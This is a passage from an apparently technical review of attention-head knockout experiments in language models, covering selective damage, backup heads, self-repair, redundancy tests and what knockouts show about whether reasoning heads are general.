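| Qwen-2.5-14B | Rhyming | ARC Challenge (3.4), HellaSwag (3.1), MMLU (3.0) |

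The 4.1-point fall in Llama-3.2-1B is large for a model that scores only 45.9% on MMLU when intact. That score is about 21 points above guessing, so the knockout removed about a fifth of the model's above-chance performance, a larger share than Qwen-2.5-7B lost on HellaSwag in either case.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the HellaSwag scores also varied widely between searches, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points for coding heads and 7.0 for rhyming heads. Some searches probably found a head with a much broader role than those the other searches found. One first-layer head appears in this model's published lists for both mathematics and rhyming.

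All four controls ask the model to choose between given answers, whereas GSM8K and MBPP require long written answers with many dependent steps. Coding was therefore the best available control for mathematics, and vice versa. Testing each knockout on the other task would also have checked for a double dissociation with little extra work. But the tables of results by benchmark leave those cells blank, so they don't show whether knocking out the mathematics heads impairs coding.

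### Universal heads

The search sometimes returned universal heads, which affect many tasks at once. Bair and colleagues list ten across the three Llama models, all in the first two layers. The term "universal" is slightly too strong, because none of the ten changed the rhyming score by even one point.

Without one of these heads, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP, it wrote a function that checks for prime numbers regardless of the problem. These errors suggest that the head supports coherent output in general rather than mathematics or programming specifically.

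The table includes this head, L1H29, and three others. The labels give the layer and the head, both counted from zero. L0H14 is the single head described earlier, whose removal from Llama-3.2-3B reduced the MMLU score to chance, and it isn't one of the universal heads.

| Model | Head removed | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 78.5% | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| | L1H29 | 1.2% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
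| | L1H31 | 1.3% | 31.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 65.7% | 70.5% | 60.4% |
| | L0H23 | 62.8% | 32.9% | 60.1% |
| | L0H14 | 64.4% | 69.0% | 23.7% |

Removing L1H31 takes GSM8K almost to zero, HumanEval to zero, and HellaSwag close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU falls by only 0.2 points, so with MMLU as the only control, L1H31 would look like a nearly perfect mathematics circuit. Three of the ten universal heads change MMLU by less than half a point when removed.

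The two heads from Llama-3.2-3B form a double dissociation between HellaSwag and MMLU, two benchmarks that Bair and colleagues treat as measures of general ability. The format of the tests is a more likely explanation than separate modules for continuing everyday stories and for academic knowledge. Evaluation software usually scores MMLU by the letter of the answer and HellaSwag by the full text of each continuation, so L0H14 may help to pick letters and L0H23 may help to process longer text.

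Other results support the idea that the effect of removing L0H14 depends on the test's format. Removing it also reduced scores to about chance on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that has the same structure as MMLU. But scores rose by 0.4 points on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test that software often grades by the text of the answer. Bair and colleagues found a second head like this in the same model and one in Llama-3.2-1B, but none in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the five heads selected for each WMDP subject lowered scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points.

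Bair and colleagues removed universal heads from the target sets before testing them. This is reasonable when the aim is to find specialised heads, but it excludes the least selective results. The 24 combinations therefore show how selective the damage is after filtering, but not how often the most important heads for a task are specific to it.

### Model size

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities in fewer heads, because larger models lose more points when five heads are removed. For mathematics in the Llama family, that difference comes entirely from the smallest model. The 3B and 8B models both lose about 41 points and the 1B model loses 23, but the 1B model starts at only 32.9%, so it couldn't lose 41.

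As a share of the original score, the trend reverses: the loss falls from 69% in the smallest model to 62% in the next and 52% in the largest. This comparison isn't fair either, because five heads are about 1% of the heads in the 1B model and 0.5% in the 8B model. The Qwen models show no steady trend by either measure. Knocking out the same percentage of heads in each model, and reporting losses as shares as well as points, would test the claim better.

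For code, model family matters far more than size. Every Llama model lost about a fifth of its MBPP score, while every Qwen model lost more than nine tenths. Llama models may spread programming over more heads. Alternatively, the Qwen models may depend on a few heads to produce code in the format the benchmark requires.

### Recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation between remembering facts and reasoning. They recorded a model's internal activity on prompts of each kind, identified layers, heads and MLP neurons that favoured one kind, and then zeroed or replaced them. Accuracy changed as follows:

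| Components removed | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

The study finds the right pattern and includes a comparison set, but it uses only 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. Each answer therefore counts for 3.3 percentage points, and a 15-point fall is four or five answers. Even if five answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. A change of 2% is less than one answer, so the figures are presumably averages over repeated tests on the same few prompts.

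The abstract mentions the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the experiments cover only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The conclusion lists Llama 3 and Mistral as future work. The paper doesn't state how many components each knockout removed.

Some of the reasoning prompts are puzzles from linguistics competitions, which test reasoning well because the model must infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from translated sentences. In others, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. It could answer these without reasoning, either from memory or by copying "Europe" from the prompt.

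The criterion for specialisation is also loose, labelling 583 of the model's 784 heads (74%) as specialised for recall, reasoning or a mixture. Recall and reasoning prompts differ in wording and layout as well as in the thinking they require, and any of these differences could make a head more active on one kind of prompt. Fartale and colleagues also claim that later layers handle reasoning, but their cross-validated results assign reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18, and recall to most of the layers in between.

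This is a pilot study at best. Ma and colleagues' much larger experiment on retrieval and recall heads is better evidence that recall can be separated from other functions in a Qwen model.

### Grammar, sums and word problems

Another approach is to find a set of heads for each of several tasks and see how much the sets overlap. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) did this in Gemma-9B for three yes-or-no judgements: whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sum is correct, and whether a short word problem ends with the right number.

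The search first switches off blocks of five neighbouring layers to find the quarter of layers that matter most for the task. Within those layers, it looks for the smallest set of heads in which any ten, switched back on, recover at least a quarter of the lost performance. For sums, switching off the critical layers lowered the score from 99% to 55%, so any ten heads in the set must bring it back to at least 66%.

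Chowdhary and colleagues call such sets sufficient, but in a weaker sense than usual. The layers outside the critical quarter keep running, and 66% is only 16 points above guessing. The score also measures how well a simple classifier can separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final-layer vectors, rather than how well the model itself answers. Those vectors may contain information that the classifier can read even when the model answers wrongly.

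They ran the search 20 times per task and measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads in either set. When they included heads that the search chose less consistently, the grammar and sums sets overlapped by about 20%. With a stricter cut-off, that overlap was about 9%, and the overlap between sums and word problems was 10%. The most consistently chosen heads had almost no overlap. They conclude that tasks share many weak heads but have their own "super-heads".

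The decline in overlap is weak evidence for this, because smaller sets overlap less by chance. Two random sets overlap by about 33% on average if each contains half of a model's heads, but by under 3% if each contains 5% of them. The difference between 9% and 10% is also too small to show that sums share more important heads with word problems than with grammar.

Repeated searches for the same task didn't always find the same heads, which Chowdhary and colleagues take as a sign that several equivalent circuits may exist. This makes overlap between tasks hard to interpret without a baseline. If two searches for sums overlapped by only 12%, for example, a 10% overlap between sums and word problems would suggest that the two tasks use almost the same heads. The researchers also never removed one task's heads and tested the model on another task, so their results can't show whether the damage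 would be selective.

### How often the damage is selective

Removing the mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by about half or more in all six of Bair and colleagues' models, with little change on the controls. In two of the three Llama models, it also impaired plain arithmetic. Removing the coding heads caused large and mostly selective damage in the Qwen models, subject to the check on format, but the results are much less clear in the Llama models. Llama-3.2-1B lost 21% of its MBPP score and 13% of its above-chance score on ARC Challenge, although the second loss is only 1.7 points and could be noise.

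These models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters and come from two families, so the results are a poor guide to much larger models. The results also show selectivity only against multiple-choice tests. They don't show whether removing the heads for one kind of long written reasoning leaves another kind intact.

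## When removing a head that is in use changes little

A small drop in the score doesn't show that a head is unused, because something else may be covering for it. In the simplest case, two heads both supply the answer, like the lamp's two switches wired in parallel. Suppose heads A and B each add 3 to the score of the right option, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is at least 2:

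| Head A | Head B | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 6 | Right |
| Off | On | 3 | Right |
| On | Off | 3 | Right |
| Off | Off | 0 | Wrong |

Removing head A or head B alone does not reduce performance, so a ranking by individual damage puts both at the bottom. Random comparison sets are also unlikely to show the effect of removing both, since a set of ten heads drawn from 1,000 includes both A and B only about once in 11,000 draws.

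Necessity is therefore relative to what is left intact. Let $F(M \setminus K)$ be the score of model $M$ after researchers remove a set of heads $K$. The necessity of head $h$, given that $K$ is already gone, is:

$$N(h \mid K) = F(M \setminus K) - F(M \setminus (K \cup \{h\}))$$

An ordinary single-head knockout measures only $N(h \mid \varnothing)$, with every other head in place. For A this is zero, although $N(A \mid \{B\})$, measured with B already removed, equals the model's entire performance on the task.

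The same problem affects control tasks. A stable MMLU score shows that the model can do MMLU without the removed heads, but it may still normally use them. If other heads can replace them on general knowledge but not on deduction, the knockout will damage only deduction, even though both tasks normally use the removed heads.

### Backup heads in a known circuit

When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads limited the damage to 5%. To find the backups, they repeated their original search on the damaged model, changing one head's output while holding the other heads fixed and measuring the direct effect on the final logits. They chose eight heads with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

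Only four of the eight heads had behaved like the main name-copying heads before the knockout. Two others had copied both names equally. Part of the recovery also came from heads that normally make the right name less likely. After the knockout, this effect weakened, and one of these heads began to make the right name more likely.

The size of the drop depends on the details of the experiment. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads and lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

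"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that they sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no head has been removed. They also start copying names if they receive the input that the main heads normally get. This suggests that they can always copy names, but do little in these sentences because an earlier head has already copied the name.

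### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backups, Wang and colleagues couldn't rely on a single comparison between their circuit and the full model. They used three criteria, where $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit |
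| Minimality | For every head $v$ in the circuit, some $K$ makes $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ large |

In the two-head example, a circuit containing only A is faithful, because A alone gives the right answer. It is not complete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty while the model still has B. A circuit containing both heads is complete and minimal, because each head matters once the other is gone.

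The GPT-2 circuit differs from the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, which makes it 87% faithful. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name differs by only 0.1, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only test. But when researchers remove a whole class of heads from both, such as the name-copying heads, the full model does much better than the simpler circuit because it still has its backup heads.

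The full circuit matched the model well when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then searched for the worst mismatch by building subsets one head at a time, and found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score. The simpler circuit did about as badly in this search. The full circuit is therefore incomplete, but the worst subsets mix heads from several classes, so it is hard to tell what is missing.

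Every head passed the minimality test, but the test required a change of only 1% of the model's score. Removing one of the four heads that suppress the repeated name lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24 when the other three are already gone. For two of the backup heads, the drop is only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after all the main name-copying heads and the opposing heads are gone.

The measure also ignores the direction of the change. With two of the three main name-copying heads gone, removing the third raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as evidence that the head is needed, just as a fall would. It isn't surprising that the same circuit failed Shi and colleagues' stricter minimality test.

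### How the rest of the model compensates

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which trains a model to cope with missing components. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in models trained without dropout, another layer similarly compensated. So dropout can't be required for this behaviour, though it may encourage it.

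Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They started with a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later in the model reacts, removing the head should lower that logit by exactly this amount. Self-repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the model has recovered 60% of the loss.

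Researchers found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete on average, but its size had no typical percentage and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. The measurements cover only direct effects on the next token, which may be a poor guide to heads that affect the output through long chains of later computation.

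Some of the repair requires no other head or MLP to react. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, so the factor falls to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes, the effect on the correct logit is:

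$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$ rather than $-0.5$. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19, or 38%, of the lost direct effect.

Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M helped most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% when the head's output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with the mean and 100% when it was zeroed. Zeroing tends to change the length of the stream most, so Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeroing or holding the scaling factor at its original value during the knockout.

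They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they give the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a smaller amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, rescaling would make up for about 0.15 by the first description and at most about 0.09 by the second. They treat the estimate as rough.

This final rescaling matters more for logits than for accuracy. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from any fixed bias, so it can't by itself move the right answer back above a wrong one.

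Removing a head can also change little because later components partly cancel its output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of it, but they differ between prompts. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

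Anti-erasure and backup heads both count as self-repair, but a small drop after a knockout means different things in the two cases. With anti-erasure, the drop accurately measures what the head achieved, because its net contribution in the intact model was 0.3. If a dormant backup took over instead, the removed head had been producing the whole effect, and the drop understates its contribution.

Rushing and Nanda also speculate that backups exist because each layer may improve on a provisional answer, so any of several heads can do a task if no earlier head has done it. They found heads whose effect shrinks when their own output is added to their input, as if that output signalled that the task was done. But they also observed informally that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so this can't explain every head.

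They are fairly optimistic about finding circuits despite self-repair. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank near the top even when self-repair hides a large fraction of their measured effects. This can fail on a narrow task, as it does for the name-copying heads, which lose almost all of their measured effect.

### A circuit made of many weak heads

Knocking out one head can also have little effect because a large group of heads contributes to the task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied models that learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. Sentences about food might be labeled "foo" and sentences about animals "bar", and the model must then label a new sentence. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

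They describe the process as a lookup in which heads in the middle layers attach each sentence's class to the label that follows it. About 90 later heads, which they call readers, then match the new sentence's class to a stored one and copy its label. In Qwen3-4B, removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09. Removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The average margin they report for such prompts is 0.68, so the group is necessary although no single reader in it is.

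Gao and Gao therefore say their circuit fails minimality. Wang and colleagues used a weaker criterion, which a head passes if it becomes necessary after other heads are removed. Gao and Gao acknowledge they didn't run this test, so their circuit might pass it.

To test whether the readers are interchangeable, they removed 17 of the 20, which lowered the margin by 0.89 on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the remaining three readers' output by four reduced the drop only to 0.46, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The removed readers must therefore supply something the other three lack, unlike A and B in the two-head example.

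Another result shows that individual effects can be misleading. When the heads in layers 22 and 23 that were not yet part of the circuit were removed one at a time, the gains and losses almost cancelled, adding up to a loss of 0.01. Removing them all together caused a loss of 0.36.

### Keeping only the named heads

Gao and Gao also ran the opposite test, keeping 79 named heads and the late MLPs and replacing the output of every other head. They did this only at the final position, where the model predicts the label. Every earlier position ran normally, so the test shows whether the named heads can read the stored labels, not whether they can store them. Adding the reported changes to the intact margins gives these results, with replacements taken from other prompts:

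| Heads kept at the final position | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of similar size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The paper reports that the 79 heads preserve about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the figures come to 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. With no heads kept, the model still has a margin of 0.19 on rare words, so part of the 59% doesn't come from the 79 heads.

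The set of 189 heads includes 110 that they added after a further search with ordinary words as labels. They call this circuit complete within the layers where the lookup takes place, because keeping only these heads gives a margin at least as large as the intact model's. But on symbols, the circuit's margin is more than two and a half times the model's. Wang and colleagues define faithfulness by the gap between the two, which here is 0.89, large compared with the intact margin of 0.55. The circuit is sufficient for choosing the right label, but it doesn't reproduce the whole model's behavior, because many of the heads left out lower the margin.

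The replacement values matter even more here than in an ordinary knockout, because the test replaces more than 1,000 heads. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the margin turned negative whether they kept the named heads, random heads or none. The replacements had disrupted the model so badly that the test results couldn't be used to distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

They also found and corrected an error in the first version of their test, which took each replacement from the next prompt in the dataset. With symbol labels, the next prompt had the same sentences and a different pair of invented labels, so the heads that were supposed to be uninformative still carried information about the answer. With this error, the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49, but with properly matched prompts it fell short by 0.28. With ordinary words as labels, the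 next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the replacements gave the model evidence for the wrong answer.

### More than one sufficient set

Redundancy also means several different circuits can pass a keep-only test. *Causal Head Gating* looks for them by multiplying each head's output by a fitted gate between 0 and 1. It fits the gates once favouring open gates and once favouring closed ones. If a head's gate stays open even when the fit favours closing it, the head is facilitating, and removing it should hurt performance. If the gate stays closed even when the fit favours opening it, the head is interfering, and removing it should help.

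In the two-head example, a fit that favours closed gates can leave just one of A and B open, and the choice may vary between runs, so A may look essential in one run and useless in another. The study reports that Llama 3 models contain multiple small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task. Finding one such set therefore doesn't show that the intact model relies on it, or that its heads have the same role when other heads are active.

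### When removing a head helps

Some heads make the right answer less likely, so removing them raises the score. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the circuit Wang and colleagues traced. The circuit's logit difference is about 3.1 or 3.3 with one of them removed, depending on which, and 4.07 with both removed, higher than the intact model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

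Removing heads can raise a model's score without improving the model. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads, which they call brakes, that write against the most recent label. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but the model then tended to favour whichever label came last. This made it more sensitive to the order of its examples, so a test that always used the same order could miss the harm.

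Removing heads with opposite effects can also hide damage. If a target set contains one head that raises the score by 5 points and another that lowers it by 5, removing both may leave the score unchanged. A control score may stay stable for the same reason. To check, researchers can group the heads by whether removing each one raises or lowers the score, then test the removal of each group separately on new questions.

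### Testing for redundancy

Researchers have to remove heads in groups to detect redundancy, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. The damage curves described earlier help when the ranking places backup heads near the top, which a ranking made on the intact model often won't do.

Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper way to find backups. They remove a known set of heads $S$ and measure how much more every other head then matters. In simplified form, the score for head $u$ is:

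$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{damage}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \text{damage}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

If $S$ contains only head A, the damage from removing B grows from zero to the loss of the whole answer, while the damage from removing a useless head stays at zero. On the intact model, B and a useless head can be provably indistinguishable, even to methods that use each head's activation and the slope of the output with respect to it. The score needs only two measurements per candidate.

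On the GPT-2 circuit, a documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. This test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by their effects after removing the main heads. Better evidence comes from removing the main heads and holding the recovered ones at their normal outputs so that they can't compensate. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply.

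Researchers could use the same method on a control task such as MMLU. After removing the deduction heads, they would look for heads that have become more important to MMLU accuracy, then compare removing those heads alone with removing both sets. If accuracy holds when either set is removed alone but collapses when both are removed, general knowledge probably relies on the deduction heads or on a function they share with their backups. Removing the suspected backups together with random sets of heads would show whether the collapse comes from losing too many heads.

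Small circuits make such tests easier. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. Removing any single connection from its circuits of at most eight connections lowered accuracy by at least 5 points, but in its largest circuit for completing code documentation, no single removal lowered it that much. Even the small circuits contained pairs of connections whose effects depended on each other. The extra training changes the model, so the results don't show how the original model performed the task.

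Pairing every knockout with a keep-only test gives four possible results:

| | Knockout lowers the score sharply | Knockout changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Circuit alone keeps the ability** | Sufficient, with no adequate substitute | Sufficient, but other parts can do the job too |
| **Circuit alone loses the ability** | Necessary, but incomplete | Probably minor, unless other heads mask its role |

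The top-right result occurs in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that predict the next word in 16 simple story prompts. With 20 neurons kept, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the target word. But removing the same neurons cut that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of them. For some prompts, a small circuit was enough to make the prediction, yet the model kept more than a fifth of the target word's probability without that circuit.

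Keep-only tests are harder to apply to deduction, because the circuit also needs the heads that read the question and write out the answer. Researchers can restrict the test to the token where the model selects the next rule, as Gao and Gao did with labels, and leave earlier positions intact. They should then repeat the test keeping a random set of heads, and again keeping none, since the intact positions may already contain most of the answer.

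## What selective damage shows about generality

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their deduction heads were general as well as important. In a knockout study, "general" can mean at least five things:

1. **The heads matter on other datasets.** Removing them lowers scores on a benchmark that played no part in finding them, and lowers them more than removing comparison heads does.
2. **They matter in other prompt formats.** Removing them does similar damage to the same questions in symbols and in plain English, or as open questions and as multiple choice.
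3. **They matter for other kinds of reasoning.** Removing heads found on deduction also harms arithmetic, for example, but spares tasks that need no reasoning.
4. **Other models have heads like them.** Researchers who repeat the search and the knockout in a different model get the same result.
5. **They carry out the same computation each time.** If they match a rule's condition to known facts in one prompt, they do that in every prompt where the model uses them.

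A knockout can support the first four claims but not the fifth, because it replaces the heads' output without revealing what that output did. A head might match rules to facts in one prompt and names to dates in another. Removing it would harm both tasks, just as it would if the head did the same thing in both.

### The case for generality

The best argument for generality is that Nguyen and colleagues found the heads using their own puzzles but tested them on other researchers' benchmarks. Knocking out the heads ruined performance on both ProntoQA and ProofWriter. If the heads mattered only because of a quirk in the puzzles, such as the use of letters for statements, removing them should have done little harm on these benchmarks. Heads that make up about 3% of a model are unlikely to be essential to two outside benchmarks by coincidence.

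This is good evidence for the first claim. Its bearing on deduction is weaker, because the result is about equally likely under explanations that don't involve deduction. To see this, suppose we start with three equally plausible explanations and assign each an invented probability of producing the collapse on the benchmarks:

| What the heads serve | Probability before | Chance of the collapse | Probability after |
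|---|---|---|---|
| A quirk of the letter puzzles | 33.3% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Something else the tests share, such as their format | 33.3% | 90% | 48.6% |
| Deduction | 33.3% | 90% | 48.6% |

The result almost rules out the first explanation, but the other two remain equally likely. More benchmarks in the same format would not distinguish between them.

The transfer from GSM8K to Arithmetic in two of Bair and colleagues' Llama models is less vulnerable to this problem, because GSM8K requires a written solution while Arithmetic compares the probabilities of given answers.

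### The shared-format objection

The puzzles and both benchmarks shared a symbolic notation. If the heads help the model use this notation, look up numbered rules or follow the solved examples, removing them would ruin performance on all three tests even if the heads do no deduction.

*How to think step-by-step* gives some support to the lookup explanation. The heads it found for inference could still handle decisions and copying when every other head was knocked out, even though there were fewer of them than in the sets found for those steps. The study's explanation is that inferring "A is C" from "A is B" and "B is C" requires the model to decide which earlier word it needs and copy it. If so, simple deduction is partly lookup, and few heads may serve one without the other.

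Varying the task and the format separately can distinguish these explanations. Researchers could take one set of rules about invented animals, write it both in the notation and in plain English, and ask a deduction question and a lookup question about each version. The explanations predict different results:

| Task after the knockout | If the heads serve deduction | If they serve the notation | If they serve lookup |
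|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction in the notation | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Deduction in plain English | Falls | Survives | Falls |
| Lookup in the notation | Survives | Falls | Falls |
| Lookup in plain English | Survives | Survives | Falls |

Nguyen and colleagues' deduction tests all belong in the top row, where the predictions are identical. Real results will be less clear-cut, so researchers should compare the sizes of the losses, using lookup questions as long and as difficult as the deductions.

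One more task could test whether the heads help the model follow instructions. The prompt could ask the model to alphabetize the facts one at a time, updating a running list after each. This requires following a strict procedure but no rules or deduction. If the model fails in both formats with the heads knocked out, the heads probably help it follow worked examples of any kind.

The same idea can also guide the choice of heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* studied everyday questions, such as where a painting is after someone turns around. Each question had three variants that changed the relation, for example by replacing "north of" with "south of", and three that changed irrelevant content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. Patching each head with its output from the variants showed whether the head was more sensitive to the relation or to the content.

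The researchers then zeroed each group of heads in Gemma-4-12B and compared the model's answers with people's. Removing content-sensitive heads quickly made the answers less like people's, while removing relation-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. Accuracy across 15 models followed the same pattern, but the evidence was much weaker. Someone who saw only the result for the content-sensitive heads might have concluded that they process spatial relations, when patching had picked them for their sensitivity to what the painting was.

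For deduction, one group of variants would change a rule so that a different conclusion follows, and the other would keep the logic but rewrite the rule in another notation. Variants in the second group are harder to patch because the two versions have different numbers of tokens. Patching only the last token before the answer avoids this problem, but it will miss heads that act earlier in the prompt.

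### Do the same heads matter in every format?

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including opposites, translations and plurals. They wrote each relation as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions in English. They then used activation patching to find the attention heads with the largest causal effects in four Llama and Qwen models.

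In Llama-3.1-70B, three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, while six ranked in the top ten only for multiple choice. The researchers also moved each head's output from a prompt in one format to a prompt in another. The last column of the table shows how many of the five most effective heads were also among the top five in the ordinary ranking:

| Output taken from | Moved into | Largest effect of one head | Heads in common |
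|---|---|---|---|
| Open, French | Open, English | 0.41 | 4 of 5 |
| Open, English | Open, French | 0.22 | 4 of 5 |
| Multiple choice | Open, English | 0.23 | 3 of 5 |
| Multiple choice | Open, French | 0.12 | 4 of 5 |
| Open, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 of 5 |
| Open, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 of 5 |

Many of the same heads therefore matter for open questions in both languages. The evidence for multiple choice is harder to interpret because hardly any head had an effect when its output came from an open question. The order of the heads in the last two rows could be mostly noise.

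Two other studies report higher overlap. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) ranked heads on English opposites alone and then on three formats together, and the top 100 heads in the two rankings overlapped by 89%. But the second ranking includes the English prompts, which will dominate the average if heads have much larger effects on them than on the other prompts. Two rankings with no prompts in common would be a better test. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that two styles of prompt for the same task shared an average of 73% of what it calls lexical task heads.

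None of these overlaps comes from a knockout experiment. To support the second claim directly, researchers would rank heads on open questions, remove the top-ranked ones, and measure the damage to performance on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. They would then repeat the experiment with the two formats swapped.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format. They compared each head's outputs across all the prompts and ranked the heads by how similar those outputs were for prompts that shared a relation. In every model, at most one of the top ten heads in this ranking was also in the top ten by causal effect, as measured by patching.

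In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by their patching effects and, separately, by how format-independent their outputs were. The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They then removed heads from the top of each ranking in 17 models. Removing the heads with large patching effects lowered average accuracy by as much as 42.6 points more than random removal did. For the heads with format-independent outputs, the difference reached 20.7 points. These gaps came after removing 12.5% and 19.5% of all heads, so they are evidence about large groups of heads rather than a compact circuit.

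### Other kinds of reasoning

If removing deduction heads also ruins arithmetic, the heads might serve reasoning in general, or they might do something that nearly every task needs.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how common this second possibility may be. They found circuits in five models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and the sentence about Mary and John. They extracted each circuit from 1,000 examples and tested the knockouts on 200 new ones. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, so these circuits were necessary by the usual standard.

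Then they removed each task's circuit and tested the model on the other five tasks. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. A researcher who tested the addition circuit only on Boolean logic could easily have mistaken it for a general reasoning circuit.

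These circuits contained whole MLPs as well as attention heads, and in the two Gemma 2 models, the first method's circuits were almost entirely MLPs. The result is therefore weaker evidence about knocking out heads alone, although the few heads shared by the Llama-3.2-3B circuits also had general-purpose roles.

The third claim therefore requires evidence that the knockout impairs at least two kinds of reasoning but doesn't impair performance on several tasks without reasoning. Those tasks should include lookup and long factual answers as well as MMLU.

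### Other models

"The same heads" can't mean heads with the same labels in two separately trained models. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, so there's no reason for the third head of layer 10 to do the same thing in both. Trott lists five ways in which heads in different models could correspond:

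- They perform the same function.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They emerge at a similar stage of training.
- They interact with other components in similar ways.
- Their weights have a similar geometry.

Trott tested two of these, depth and stage of training, on heads that attend to the previous token. The test used nine training runs, with different random starting points, for each of four sizes of Pythia. Strong attention to the previous token consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but the heads' position varied much more than the timing.

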